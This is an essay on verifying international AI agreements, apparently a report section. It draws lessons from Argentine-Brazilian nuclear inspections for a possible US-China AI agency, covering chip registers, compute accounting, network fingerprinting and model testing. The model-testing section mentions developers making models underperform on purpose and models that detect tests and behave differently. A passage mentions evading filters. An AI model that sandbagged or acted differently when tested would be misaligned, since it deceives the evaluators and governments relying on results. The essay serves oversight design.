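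Brazil's official position is that each country can decide for itself whether to sign the protocol. The head of its navy's nuclear programme, Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, personally opposes it. His programme has the most to protect, and he says in a BBC interview that Brazil can't accept anything that would compromise its defence. The interview appears in Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026).

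Argentina has more to gain from signing than Brazil because it exports more nuclear technology, and signing might reassure foreign buyers and regulators about its programme. The Carnegie Endowment reports that advisers to President Mauricio Macri favoured signing in 2016. A group of Argentine academics and security specialists replied that if Argentina acted alone, it would end the system the two countries had built. The present Argentine government's position is unclear.

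Neither country wants to damage ABACC, so the more willing one has a reason to wait for the other. The same could happen between the United States and China if a universal AI agency offered them stricter inspections. Each might say it would accept them once the other did, and both could cite protecting their bilateral agency as a respectable reason to delay.

Argentina and Brazil also resisted wider scrutiny in 2012 and 2013, when they questioned an IAEA plan to judge each country as a whole, using all available information, instead of plant by plant. Brazil asked how the IAEA would use information from third parties and how it would measure something as subjective as a country's level of cooperation. The IAEA answered most of Brazil's concerns by promising that the plan would create no new obligations and that its analysis would not rely on guesses about a government's intentions. Any agency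 that wanted to judge an AI programme as a whole should expect the same questions.

### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil is building a submarine with a nuclear reactor and conventional weapons. No country without nuclear weapons has put such a vessel into service, so the IAEA has no established way to inspect the fuel. Inspectors cannot follow a submarine on patrol. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in April 2026 that his agency needed a technical way to confirm that the material on board when a submarine left port was still there when it returned, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *IAEA 사무총장 “한국 핵잠, 핵무기 전용 않는다는 ‘철통같은 보장’ 필요*. He was speaking about South Korea, but Brazil's submarine poses the same difficulty.

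Argentina and Brazil's 1991 bilateral treaty recognised naval propulsion as a peaceful use of nuclear energy, but this did not settle the question for other states. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement requires Brazil to make a separate arrangement with the IAEA, which must know the total quantity and composition of the fuel. The usual inspections resume once the fuel leaves naval use. The arrangement must not give the IAEA a right to approve the activity or any classified knowledge of it.

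ABACC takes part in the talks, but the arrangement will be between Brazil and the IAEA. Brazil says ABACC's tasks will include recording the quantity and composition of the fuel. Other governments are therefore looking to the IAEA on the question that worries them most.

The dates up to 2024 in the table come from the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), a report to its board.

| Date | Step |
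|---|---|
| December 2021 | Brazil tells the IAEA that it wants to begin talks |
| May 2022 | Brazil proposes special procedures for the fuel |
| October–November 2022 | The IAEA visits the sites and presents a proposal of its own |
| September 2024 | Inspectors try out a way of checking the prototype reactor's design while protecting sensitive information |
| March 2026 | The talks still have no deadline |

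As of early December 2026, there appears to be no final arrangement. Rabello gave 2037 as the submarine's launch date, and *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports a further delay of a year. But Article 13 also covers prototypes, and the navy wants its land-based reactor running by about 2031. The two sides may therefore have only five years left to agree.

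Brazil offers some reassurance by saying that the submarine's reactor will use low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a weapon unless it is enriched further. It also says it has no plant for reprocessing used fuel and no plans to build one, and that the submarine's used fuel will return to ordinary inspections once it is in dry storage. Other governments can verify only part of this, because there is no Additional Protocol to help them look for an undeclared plant.

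The IAEA's wider membership has already allowed it to seek information about Brazil's nuclear-powered submarine from a third country. In May 2024, after reports that France would keep helping Brazil with the submarine, the IAEA asked France for any information that France's Additional Protocol required it to provide. France answered that its help concerned the non-nuclear parts. ABACC has no inspection agreement with France, so it would have had no comparable right to ask.

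#### Who should approve the exception

InDepthNews argues that Brazil's arrangement, like Australia's, will set a precedent for every later country that wants nuclear-powered submarines. Australia is acquiring its submarines through AUKUS, a pact with the United States and Britain. According to the same commentary, the three partners at first claimed the authority to set the standard themselves but backed down after sustained criticism from abroad, which suggests that other small groups trying to write rules for everyone could meet similar resistance.

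Governments also disagree about who should decide. Australia wants the IAEA's secretariat to work out the technical terms with each country and then send them to the board. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a 2025 statement on Brazil, Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna opposed any parallel process, which it said could expose the secretariat to political influence. Australia needs an arrangement of its own, so it has an interest in keeping the talks technical.

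South Korea asked the IAEA for similar talks in 2026, which led the United States and China to disagree openly. On 18 November China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said that the board and all member states should decide how to monitor the South Korean fuel. Cho reports in *US Backs IAEA Authority To Negotiate South Korean Submarine Safeguards* that the US State Department answered that the IAEA already had the authority to negotiate. Each position suits the country that holds it, because South Korea and Australia are American allies. China might be less keen on a vote of all member states if it wanted the exception for itself.

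### An AI agency with no IAEA behind it

If a US-Chinese agency reported that every covered AI model had passed the agreed tests, no international body could check the report. Officials in Indonesia or Germany could test the models that companies offered to the public, but not those that American and Chinese laboratories kept for their own researchers. They also could not tell whether the two governments had quietly excused each other's failures.

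The founders could ask evaluators from a few other countries to do part of what the IAEA does for ABACC. Suppose that they invited Singapore and Brazil. The agency's secretariat would send those evaluators every inspection report, and they would join some of the visits. They would choose some of the models for testing themselves, which would avoid the weakness of the shared samples, and publish their own conclusions. Two other rules would be worth taking from the nuclear agreement, one of them in a changed form:

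- The outside evaluators could announce that they had been unable to confirm a result, without having to prove that anyone had cheated.
- Their right to visit would continue for a fixed period, perhaps a year, if the United States or China left the bilateral agreement. ABACC's arrangement lacks this protection.

Choosing the countries would be difficult. China would probably object to evaluators from an American ally such as Britain, and the United States might reject those from a country close to China. Even an acceptable group could do little more than warn other countries, because unlike the IAEA, it would have no board of member governments to demand action and no established route to the United Nations.

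The three years Marzo cites are a reason to invite outsiders early. ABACC had to convince inspectors who already knew how to measure uranium and agreed on what a good measurement was. AI evaluators do not yet share methods and standards to that degree, so a US-Chinese agency might need longer to earn their confidence. If it showed no one its work until a universal agency existed, the universal agency would have to start by checking whether years of earlier results were sound.

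Both governments would probably also want an exception for military models, as Brazil wants one for naval fuel. If each could exempt a model just by calling it military, other countries would get less assurance than Article 13 gives them. Under that article, the IAEA will know how much fuel has gone into the submarine programme, and it can inspect the fuel again when it comes out. An AI agreement could require each government to declare how many models it had exempted, and to submit an exempted model for testing before a company put it to civilian use.

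## Whether AI offers inspectors anything to count

Outside evaluators could confirm a US-Chinese agency's findings only if they and the agency could measure the same thing. ABACC and the IAEA can both weigh the same uranium. An AI agency would have three possible substitutes for uranium: the chips that models run on, the computation those chips perform, and the results of tests on finished models. Chips are the easiest to count, but governments worry about what models can do, and test results come closest to measuring that.

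### Counting chips

An AI chip is in some ways easier to account for than uranium, because each chip is a whole unit with its own identifying number, while some uranium gets stuck in pipes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from MIRI, describes a system of accounts that would need little new technology. Governments would declare their data centres and keep a register of every AI chip, with its owner and location. Inspectors would visit, pick entries at random from the register and look for those chips.

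If an operator had secretly moved 500 of a site's 10,000 chips elsewhere, inspectors who looked for 60 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The operator could not fill the gaps with borrowed chips, as a nuclear operator might with borrowed uranium, unless it could also forge the serial numbers.

Between visits, seals on the servers would reveal tampering, and cameras would record anyone who removed or replaced a chip. Inspectors could also watch what left the building, as American and Soviet inspectors did at each other's missile factories. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could have most of this working within a year or two. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and video inspection as relatively established. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also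 considers site visits usable today, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

A chip could also report its own location. Servers in known places would send it signals and time its replies, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. The weak point is the secret digital key the chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracted the key could make another chip answer in its place. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected a secure version to take at least two more years.

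New features of this kind also raise suspicions. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Chinese officials would have trouble confirming that an American chip reported only its location, as would American officials with a Chinese chip.

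#### The opening stock

A nuclear material balance starts from a known stock, but no one has a complete list of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the remainder, but about a million chips might still be unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is, and Epoch's survey of large data centres covers sites that house only about 15 per cent of the chips.

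Inspectors would therefore have to search for undeclared sites, and smaller sites are harder to find. The table, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, measures size in chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100.

| Chips at the site | Power needed | What someone outside might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual on a building of that size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
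| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Very little, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a small number, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the table also applies only if nobody is trying to hide a data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a government could put one underground or pump its heat into a large body of water. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that such efforts could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

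New chips would be easier to track than old ones. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips, and only three companies produce the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors could record each chip when it left the factory and again when it reached a data centre. The system would have to include China's own chip factories, though, and American officials would want someone other than China to check those factories' production figures. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how each country would verify the other's domestic enforcement.

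Even with a complete register of chips, inspectors would know little about what the chips were used for. Highly enriched uranium at a fuel plant is alarming in itself, but the same 10,000 chips can train a dangerous model one month and run a translation service the next. Inspectors would have to examine what the chips computed to distinguish between these uses.

### Balancing computation

Inspectors could count chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and cloud companies already bill their customers by the chip-hour. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting them with electricity meters on the servers. The operator would declare what each job was and how many chip-hours it used, and inspectors would compare the declared total with the number of chip-hours the site could have supplied.

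Take an imaginary site with 10,000 chips over a 30-day month:

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours

If the operator declares jobs that used 6.5 million, 0.7 million remain. Most of those hours may have an innocent explanation, such as chips that were idle or under repair, and the meters could confirm some of this. To see what the operator might have done with them otherwise, inspectors would convert hours into arithmetic operations. Suppose each chip can sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 40 per cent of a theoretical peak of 10¹⁵:

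700,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²⁴ operations

Whether the remainder matters depends on the limit the two countries have agreed, much as the importance of 2 missing kilograms depends on whether they are reactor fuel or plutonium. The table compares it with known training runs and with limits that various writers have proposed. The figure for 2024 comes from Wasil and colleagues, and Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits.

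| Training run or limit | Operations | Months of such remainders needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| Largest training runs as of 2024 | About 10²⁵ | 10 |
| Highest proposed ban | 10²⁷ | 1,000 |

The unexplained hours from a single month would be enough for a run that MIRI's draft forbids, but inspectors could ignore them for decades under the loosest proposal. The largest runs have probably grown since 2024, so these hours would be a smaller share of the computation needed to train a leading model today. But a developer might also combine ten sites with the same gap, which could supply 10²⁵ operations in a month. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

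A strict limit would require very precise accounts. This site could perform 10²² operations, the threshold at which MIRI's draft begins to require approval, in about 7,000 chip-hours. That is 0.1 per cent of the site's monthly chip-hours, a third of the standard error that the IAEA expects in the accounts of a uranium fuel plant.

#### The errors in the balance

The speed of the chips is the least certain number in the calculation. Baker and colleagues report that a chip may use less than 1 per cent of its theoretical capacity or as much as 90 per cent, depending on the job and on how well engineers have written the software. At 1 per cent, the 0.7 million hours would yield about 2.5 × 10²² operations, and at 90 per cent about 2.3 × 10²⁴. Inspectors cannot work out the true figure from the meters alone, because power use has no simple relationship to how much useful work a chip does.

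The declared hours may be wrong too. An operator could say that a job took longer than it did and use the difference for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest crediting each job only with the hours it should have needed:

chip-hours credited = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved)

For a job of 10²⁴ operations on the imaginary chips, this gives about 694,000 chip-hours if the developer achieved 40 per cent of peak and 556,000 if it achieved 50 per cent. If inspectors accept a figure of 40 per cent from a developer that achieved 50, it has 139,000 spare chip-hours, enough for another 2.5 × 10²³ operations. If they insist on 50 per cent when an honest developer achieved only 40, that developer will appear to be hiding 139,000 chip-hours. Inspectors could help honest developers make their software more efficient, but then the United States would be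 improving Chinese AI, or China would be improving American AI.

Repeated work causes a similar problem. During training, chips often recalculate intermediate results because storing them would take too much memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares 10²⁵ operations while its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would have to decide whether the extra 5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than DeepSeek-R1 needed, came from repeated work or from training a second model.

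### Checking what the chips did

To reduce these errors, inspectors could re-run part of a declared job. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and settings. Inspectors would choose an interval at random, repeat it in a data centre that both countries trusted, and check whether they got the same model. This resembles sending a few samples from a fuel plant to a laboratory. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the method would take one to five years to develop.

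Trials have begun on a small scale. Amodo is building a pilot that covers one rack of Nvidia chips. The firm also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both failures and successes. These are the developers' own descriptions, and one rack holds far fewer than 10,000 chips, but publishing failures should make the results from Lucid's site more useful than a demonstration.

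A cruder check would limit the connections between chips. When thousands of chips train a large model together, they constantly exchange corrections to it, while a finished model that answers written questions sends out little more than text. Operators could install network equipment that lets 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the site. Each group could still run a finished model but would be nearly useless for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to read any code. The limits might prevent some legitimate work, such as generating video, and would lose their value if developers found ways to train with less communication.

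Inspectors could also monitor power use. They would first measure a site's power use while reading the code it was running, and later investigate any departure from that pattern. If they had not read the code first, a government could probably disguise training as ordinary use by slowing it down. Scher and Thiergart think a state that wanted to cheat could tolerate losing around 20 per cent in efficiency.

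#### Watching the network

Network monitoring would concentrate on the cables into and out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would compute fingerprints of all the data passing through, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The agency would keep the codes while the operator kept the data. Inspectors could later pick some of the codes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether the declared jobs had produced it.

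Random checks work well here because the number needed does not depend on how much traffic the site handles. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, though they expect a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months. The device would make it difficult to get the results of secret work out of the building. It would not directly prevent the work, and somebody would still have to make sure that no results left by another route.

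*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users could disguise forbidden work to fool an automated check, as people now word requests to get past a chatbot's safety filters. It also predicts that cheaters who need a lot of computing power will prefer large monitored sites to small secret ones, so these checks are worth having despite their faults.

The table summarises how ready each method is, mainly on the estimates of Scher and Thiergart and the newer accounts of pilots.

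| Method | What inspectors could confirm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Register and site visits | The declared chips are at the declared site | Usable now |
| Seals and cameras | Nobody has moved or altered the chips | Usable now or soon |
| Limits on links between chips | A group of chips is not part of a large training run | Existing technology with minor changes |
| Chips that report their location | A chip is roughly where its owner says | Research, mainly on security |
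| Re-running part of a job | The operator did the work it declared | Small pilots |
| Network fingerprints | The operator's records match the traffic | Designs and small pilots |

Harack and colleagues conclude that countries cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about how AI will develop, which makes their conclusion more reassuring. But it depends on equipment that no hostile government has yet tried to defeat.

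Baker and colleagues likewise expect that cheats could get around most of the technical methods until research advances considerably. Until then, they would rely more on people, with inspectors interviewing engineers and both countries protecting employees who report violations. An engineer might reveal an undeclared site that no meter covers, but only if enough people know about the site and at least one of them is willing to talk.

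#### What a perfect balance would miss

Even if the inspectors could account for all 7.2 million chip-hours, they would still know nothing about undeclared chips. The missing 0.7 million hours equal the work of about 970 chips running all month. A secret site with 1,000 chips could do just as much, and satellites would probably miss it. Beyond a certain point, improving the accounts at a declared data centre therefore helps little unless the search for undeclared ones improves too.

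More efficient methods would also make the agreed limit out of date. At the rate of improvement that MIRI's draft treaty cites, 10²⁴ operations four years from now would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today. Each time the agency lowered its limit to keep up, more developers and smaller sites would come under inspection.

### What a test result can establish

Testing a model avoids some of this trouble because evaluators look directly for the dangerous ability, however much computation went into it. But a test score depends on how hard the evaluators try to draw out that ability, whereas the weight of a drum of uranium is the same however determined the inspector is. In the earlier illustration, a model had to solve no more than 20 of 100 hacking tasks. Two teams could both do honest work and reach different results. One might test the model and find that it solves 12 tasks. The other might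 give it better tools, allow ten attempts at each task and train it briefly on similar problems, and find that it solves 35.

This makes a breach easier to prove than compliance. If the agreed rules allow the second team's methods, a score of 35 shows that the model is over the limit, but a score of 12 doesn't show that it is under, because the model may be able to do more than the test found. Scher and Thiergart write that evaluators might miss capabilities because they lack time or access, because nobody has yet discovered the best technique, or because the developer made the model perform badly on purpose. Fixed test rules would make scores comparable between the two countries, but a developer that knew the rules could prepare for them, and people who later used the model would not have to follow them.

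Nuclear inspectors deal with dishonest operators partly by arriving unannounced. A surprise visit helps less if the AI model can detect a test. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, warns that a model may then behave differently than it does in use. Evaluators can make the tasks look more like real work or examine the model's internal activity, but Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced model has shown its full abilities.

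Results also go out of date. Developers often modify a model between an outside test and its release, so the score may not describe the released version. An agreement could require a new test after every important change, but the parties would have to decide which changes were important. A model can even become more capable without any change to its weights. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that models that reason at length can gain new abilities from extra computation while they are running. Inspectors might confirm that the weights were the ones tested and still miss that the developer was now letting the model reason for a hundred times longer.

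#### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Evaluators could at least check whether the model they tested had simply been swapped for another. A secure part of the chip would compute a fingerprint of the model's weights and software during the test, and again on the machines that later ran the model. Matching fingerprints would show that the model was the same. Scher and Thiergart consider this nearly solved in principle, but in 2024 they found that Nvidia's secure feature worked only for models small enough to run on one chip. Nvidia had also not designed it to withstand an advanced attack by someone with physical access to the chip, which a government hosting the inspectors would have.

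If a company offers the model to the public, evaluators could also repeat some of their questions through the public service and compare the answers.

A matching fingerprint also covers only the machines inspectors know about. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a developer could run the tested model at its declared data centre and a stronger one at a small secret site. Foreign intelligence services might notice if the stronger model was transforming an industry or an army. Scher and Thiergart think it would be harder to spot a model being used to develop further AI or break into computer networks, which are among the uses that most worry the United States and China.

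Test results would therefore work better as a trigger for restrictions than as proof of compliance. A developer's permission to use a model could depend on the model's score, and inspectors would then check the fingerprint, the chips and the hours to see whether the developer had complied.

### How much doubt the two governments could accept

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments of the time could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each government chose its number by making a political judgment about how much doubt it could accept, not by working from what the instruments could detect. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

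Daley, who is chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, uses this history to warn against expecting better technology to settle the matter for AI. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. A jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access if they did not fit. This resembles ABACC, although the two countries would promise only to warn each other and neither would have to stop. He draws three warnings from the history of arms control:

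- The information that shows compliance may also expose secrets, such as how quickly a country could gather its computing power in a crisis.
- Better analysis helps inspectors find cheating, but it also helps them work out other things from the same records, including records they collected years earlier.
- Politicians decide what counts as adequate verification, and opponents of an agreement can present any remaining way to cheat as a reason to reject it.

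His main argument is that these problems make one another worse. In the earlier example, American officials who saw 0.7 million unexplained chip-hours might ask for a detailed log of every job. Chinese officials might fear that the log would reveal military work and offer monthly totals instead. The totals would leave more doubt, members of Congress would call the agreement unverifiable, and American negotiators would demand still more access.

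Daley supports this with cases and reasoning but has no measure of how strong the effect is. The American and Soviet experience suggests that it need not get out of control, since those governments accepted more intrusive inspections as they gained practice with simpler ones. But their inspectors counted missiles, which did not become smaller and more powerful every year. Daley also assumes that both countries want early warning. A government that expected a short lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would have reason to refuse monitoring, however good it was.

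Timely measurements are as important as accurate ones. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have provided "information, not a warning". If the imaginary 10,000-chip site put all its chips on one job, it could complete 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, a day before the inspectors drew up their first monthly balance. Nuclear inspectors often have more time, because material taken from a fuel plant needs more processing before anyone can use it in a weapon. For AI, inspectors would need meters that report continuously and a procedure for challenging a run before it finished.

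Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University's CISS, is more hopeful about what verification can do for two countries that distrust each other. Dong thinks governments should build the means of checking first, so that they need less trust, instead of following the usual advice to rebuild trust and then cooperate. The American and Soviet inspections support Dong's view better than ABACC's history does.

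Dong also wants verification to be adversarial, designed on the assumption that a party will try to cheat. Because models change quickly and may detect when they are being tested, a single certificate would not be enough. Independent evaluators would have to keep checking models after release, using tests that other teams could repeat and records that nobody could alter unnoticed.

China has a particular reason to ask that the tests be designed jointly. Dong complains that American institutions set most of the standards for judging American models, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" also protect American companies and justify export controls. If CAISI alone wrote the tests, a Chinese developer that failed one could dismiss the result as industrial policy. Dong concedes that a Chinese safety pledge without outside checks offers Washington little reassurance. Scientists from both countries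 would therefore have to agree on which abilities to test and what evidence to require.

Dong is probably too confident about the technology. The essay says modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that a computation took place without revealing the model. That is true of some computations under controlled conditions, but Harack and colleagues do not think anyone could yet verify compliance with rules across whole data centres. Daley adds that even with a flawless proof, governments would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept and whom to trust with doubtful evidence.

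They agree that technical work should start before negotiators fix their positions. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the nuclear test ban. AI would need much shorter cycles, and he suggests beginning with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. In one exercise, a Chinese team could hide a training run among the ordinary jobs on a rented cluster while an American team looked for it, and then the teams could swap roles. Neither team would have to use its country's best model, and negotiators would have a measured error to discuss.

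## Whether rivals can examine each other's models and keep their secrets

Even a reliable test doesn't help if the developer won't let a rival's evaluators run it. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, where Brazil was building a commercial uranium enrichment plant and did not want anyone to see the machines. Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA eventually found a way for inspectors to check the plant while much of the equipment stayed covered.

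### The panels at Resende

The machines were centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall, leaving gas slightly richer in uranium-235 near the centre. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only a little, so a plant connects many of them in a network called a cascade. The Brazilian navy had designed the centrifuges at Resende. Squassoni and Fite report in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that Brazil claimed a commercial advantage because its design used two magnetic bearings instead of one. Morrison reports in *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present* that Brazilian officials said their centrifuges were 25 per cent more efficient than existing ones. Outsiders could not check this while the design was secret.

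When IAEA inspectors visited the unfinished plant in early 2004, panels hid the centrifuges' rotors (the parts that spin) and the casings around them. Brazil argued that inspectors did not need to see the centrifuges to check whether anyone was diverting uranium. Melissa Fleming, an IAEA spokesperson, told the Arms Control Association, an American research group, that inspectors did need to see them to be "absolutely sure that no nuclear technology can be diverted".

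The plant was supposed to enrich uranium to no more than 5 per cent. But an operator could connect the same centrifuges differently to make bomb material, or add a hidden pipe that removed gas before anyone weighed it. An inspector with a clear view of the cascade could look for both. An article in *Science* that October claimed the plant would be able to make enough uranium-235 for five or six warheads a year. Brazil strongly denied such claims.

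In an official note published by the state news agency, Brazil's foreign ministry said that inspectors should have effective control over the nuclear material and that Brazil should be able to protect its technological secrets (Agência Brasil, 2004). The Quadripartite Agreement supported both aims by requiring the IAEA to preserve technological secrets and request only the minimum information it needed, while giving it the right to do whatever verification required. The agreement did not specify how much of a centrifuge inspectors had to see.

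Some critics suspected that Brazil was hiding where the design came from. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* points to Karl-Heinz Schaab, who had worked for a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco, the European enrichment company. Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and the Wisconsin Project cites evidence that he had helped Brazil too. Inspectors who saw the machines might have recognised Urenco's work. Brazil insisted that the technology was entirely its own. The inspectors did not have to settle this, because Brazil's promise to use its uranium peacefully did not cover the origin of its centrifuges.

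#### What ABACC contributed

ABACC's secretariat agreed with Brazil in September 2003 on a way to inspect the plant. Brazil's talks with the IAEA had broken off that June and did not resume until September 2004, according to Agência Brasil's *Brazil is open to inspection of nuclear facilities* (2004). In the meantime, ABACC's commission asked specialists to review the secretariat's plan. ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* (2016) records that they recommended extra measures, which the commission approved in April 2004 and Brazil accepted.

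The talks with the IAEA then started from ABACC's plan. Unannounced inspections were a particular difficulty because Brazil feared that two hours' notice would be too short to cover the sensitive parts. Brazil worked with ABACC on a procedure for these visits and presented its proposal in Vienna in September.

On 19 October IAEA inspectors saw the pipes and valves but not other parts of the centrifuges. They returned on 16 November, and over three days ABACC and the IAEA tested a method based on photographs. The method let them confirm, without looking at the centrifuges, that the first cascade matched its declared design. The head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission said this was the basis for a deal on inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. On 25 November the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle.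 He was confident it would allow "credible inspections" and protect Brazil's commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

The terms are confidential, but reports describe a compromise. Brazil made the panels smaller. It could keep the bearings in the first four cascades covered but had to redesign the casings for later ones. The IAEA gave up its demand for a full view and got extra seals or cameras at the points where gas entered and left the cascades.

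ABACC accepted Brazil's procedures months before the IAEA did. ABACC's specialists had asked for more than its secretariat had, and its plan gave the IAEA a starting point, but a critic could still say that an agency half staffed by Brazilians was too easy on Brazil. Although ABACC did much of the technical work, the IAEA had more power to insist, and Brazil reportedly agreed to show more of the equipment only after the IAEA held out.

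### Managed access

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that let a visitor check a claim without seeing protected information. At Resende, inspectors had to check that all the uranium stayed in peaceful use without seeing the design of the centrifuges. The limits worked because inspectors could do this mostly by examining the pipes and the gas.

The Additional Protocol, the stricter IAEA arrangement that Brazil has not signed, includes a formal procedure for limiting inspectors' access. Under Article 7 of the model text (IAEA 2026, reprint), a government can ask for this "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, meet safety rules, or prevent the spread of information that could help someone build a bomb. It can tell the IAEA in advance where the limits may apply. But the limits must not prevent inspectors from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that nothing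 is undeclared.

Under the protocol, inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' written notice and state their reasons, though two hours can be enough if they are already inspecting the same site. The host may accompany them but must not delay them. The protocol lists what they may do at each type of location, such as taking environmental samples or examining shipping records. At some locations, a government that cannot provide access must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

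China has had such a protocol in force since 2002 and the United States since 2009. As states with nuclear weapons, they could choose which measures to accept, so these protocols are not precedents for opening military sites. The American definition of managed access, in a copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, also covers activities "of direct national security significance". Squassoni and Fite report that Brazilian officials wanted similar exclusions in any protocol Brazil signed. China could ask for the same exclusions in an AI agreement, so American negotiators should expect any exemption for their own military models to cover Chinese ones too.

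According to the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an official analysis, the United States offered to accept IAEA inspections of its civilian nuclear plants partly to show that inspections would not expose other countries' commercial secrets. The analysis says this offer was critical to persuading countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An American AI company could make a similar gesture by letting foreign evaluators try out their procedures on one of its older models.

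### What an evaluator would see

An AI evaluator could ask for anything from chat access to a full copy of the model. The table shows what each kind of access would help to check and what it could reveal.

| Access | What it would help to check | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Interface, with safeguards on | How the model behaves for ordinary users | Answers that could help train another model |
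| Interface, with safeguards off | What the model can do if someone gets around its protections | Dangerous answers, and where the model is strongest |
| Internal records | How the developer trained the model, and whether other versions exist | Training methods, sources of data and failed experiments |
| Staff interviews | Whether the records are complete | Practical know-how, and which engineers to recruit |
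| Model weights | Almost anything about the finished model | The model itself |

The risk rises sharply at the bottom of the table because a developer can't take back copied weights the way it can withdraw access to an interface. But evaluators rarely need a copy if they can check the model's digital fingerprint.

Internal records are harder to replace, but whether evaluators need them depends on what the two countries promise. If they promised only to test models before using them, evaluators might need little more than an interface, a fingerprint of the model and a list of the machines running it. If they promised to train models in a certain way, evaluators would have to look at the training, which would put more secrets at risk because much of a company's commercial advantage lies there. Negotiators who want an early agreement should choose a promise that evaluators can check from outside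 the model, as inspectors at Resende could check the uranium from outside the centrifuges.

The records might also contain something embarrassing. A company that had copied a competitor's model might refuse to show its training data to conceal the copying, which is why critics thought Brazil was hiding its centrifuges. An inspection agreement could address this by allowing evaluators to report only on the promise they came to check. Otherwise, even companies that had kept the promise would have a reason to withhold records.

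#### When the test is the secret

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can give the visitor, the host or both useful knowledge. Suppose that American evaluators ask a Chinese model to break into a copy of a widely used email program, and it succeeds by finding a flaw that nobody knew about. The evaluators now have a way into real email systems. They could tell the program's maker, or their government could secretly use the flaw, and Chinese officials would have to assume that it would.

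A tester's questions can reveal as much as the model's answers. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult. Questions written by one country's government scientists would show the other country what those scientists think the difficult steps are. If the model answered well, both countries would learn more about how to make such a weapon. The United States and China would then be giving each other information that both have an interest in keeping from terrorists.

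Test results are sensitive too. If a model solves 17 of 100 hacking tasks, a list of those 17 shows which defences it can beat. If an agreement sets a limit of 20, the other government needs to know only that the model stayed below it. Evaluators could therefore give the full result to the joint secretariat and tell the governments only whether the model passed, unless someone disputes the result.

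### What the two countries already test

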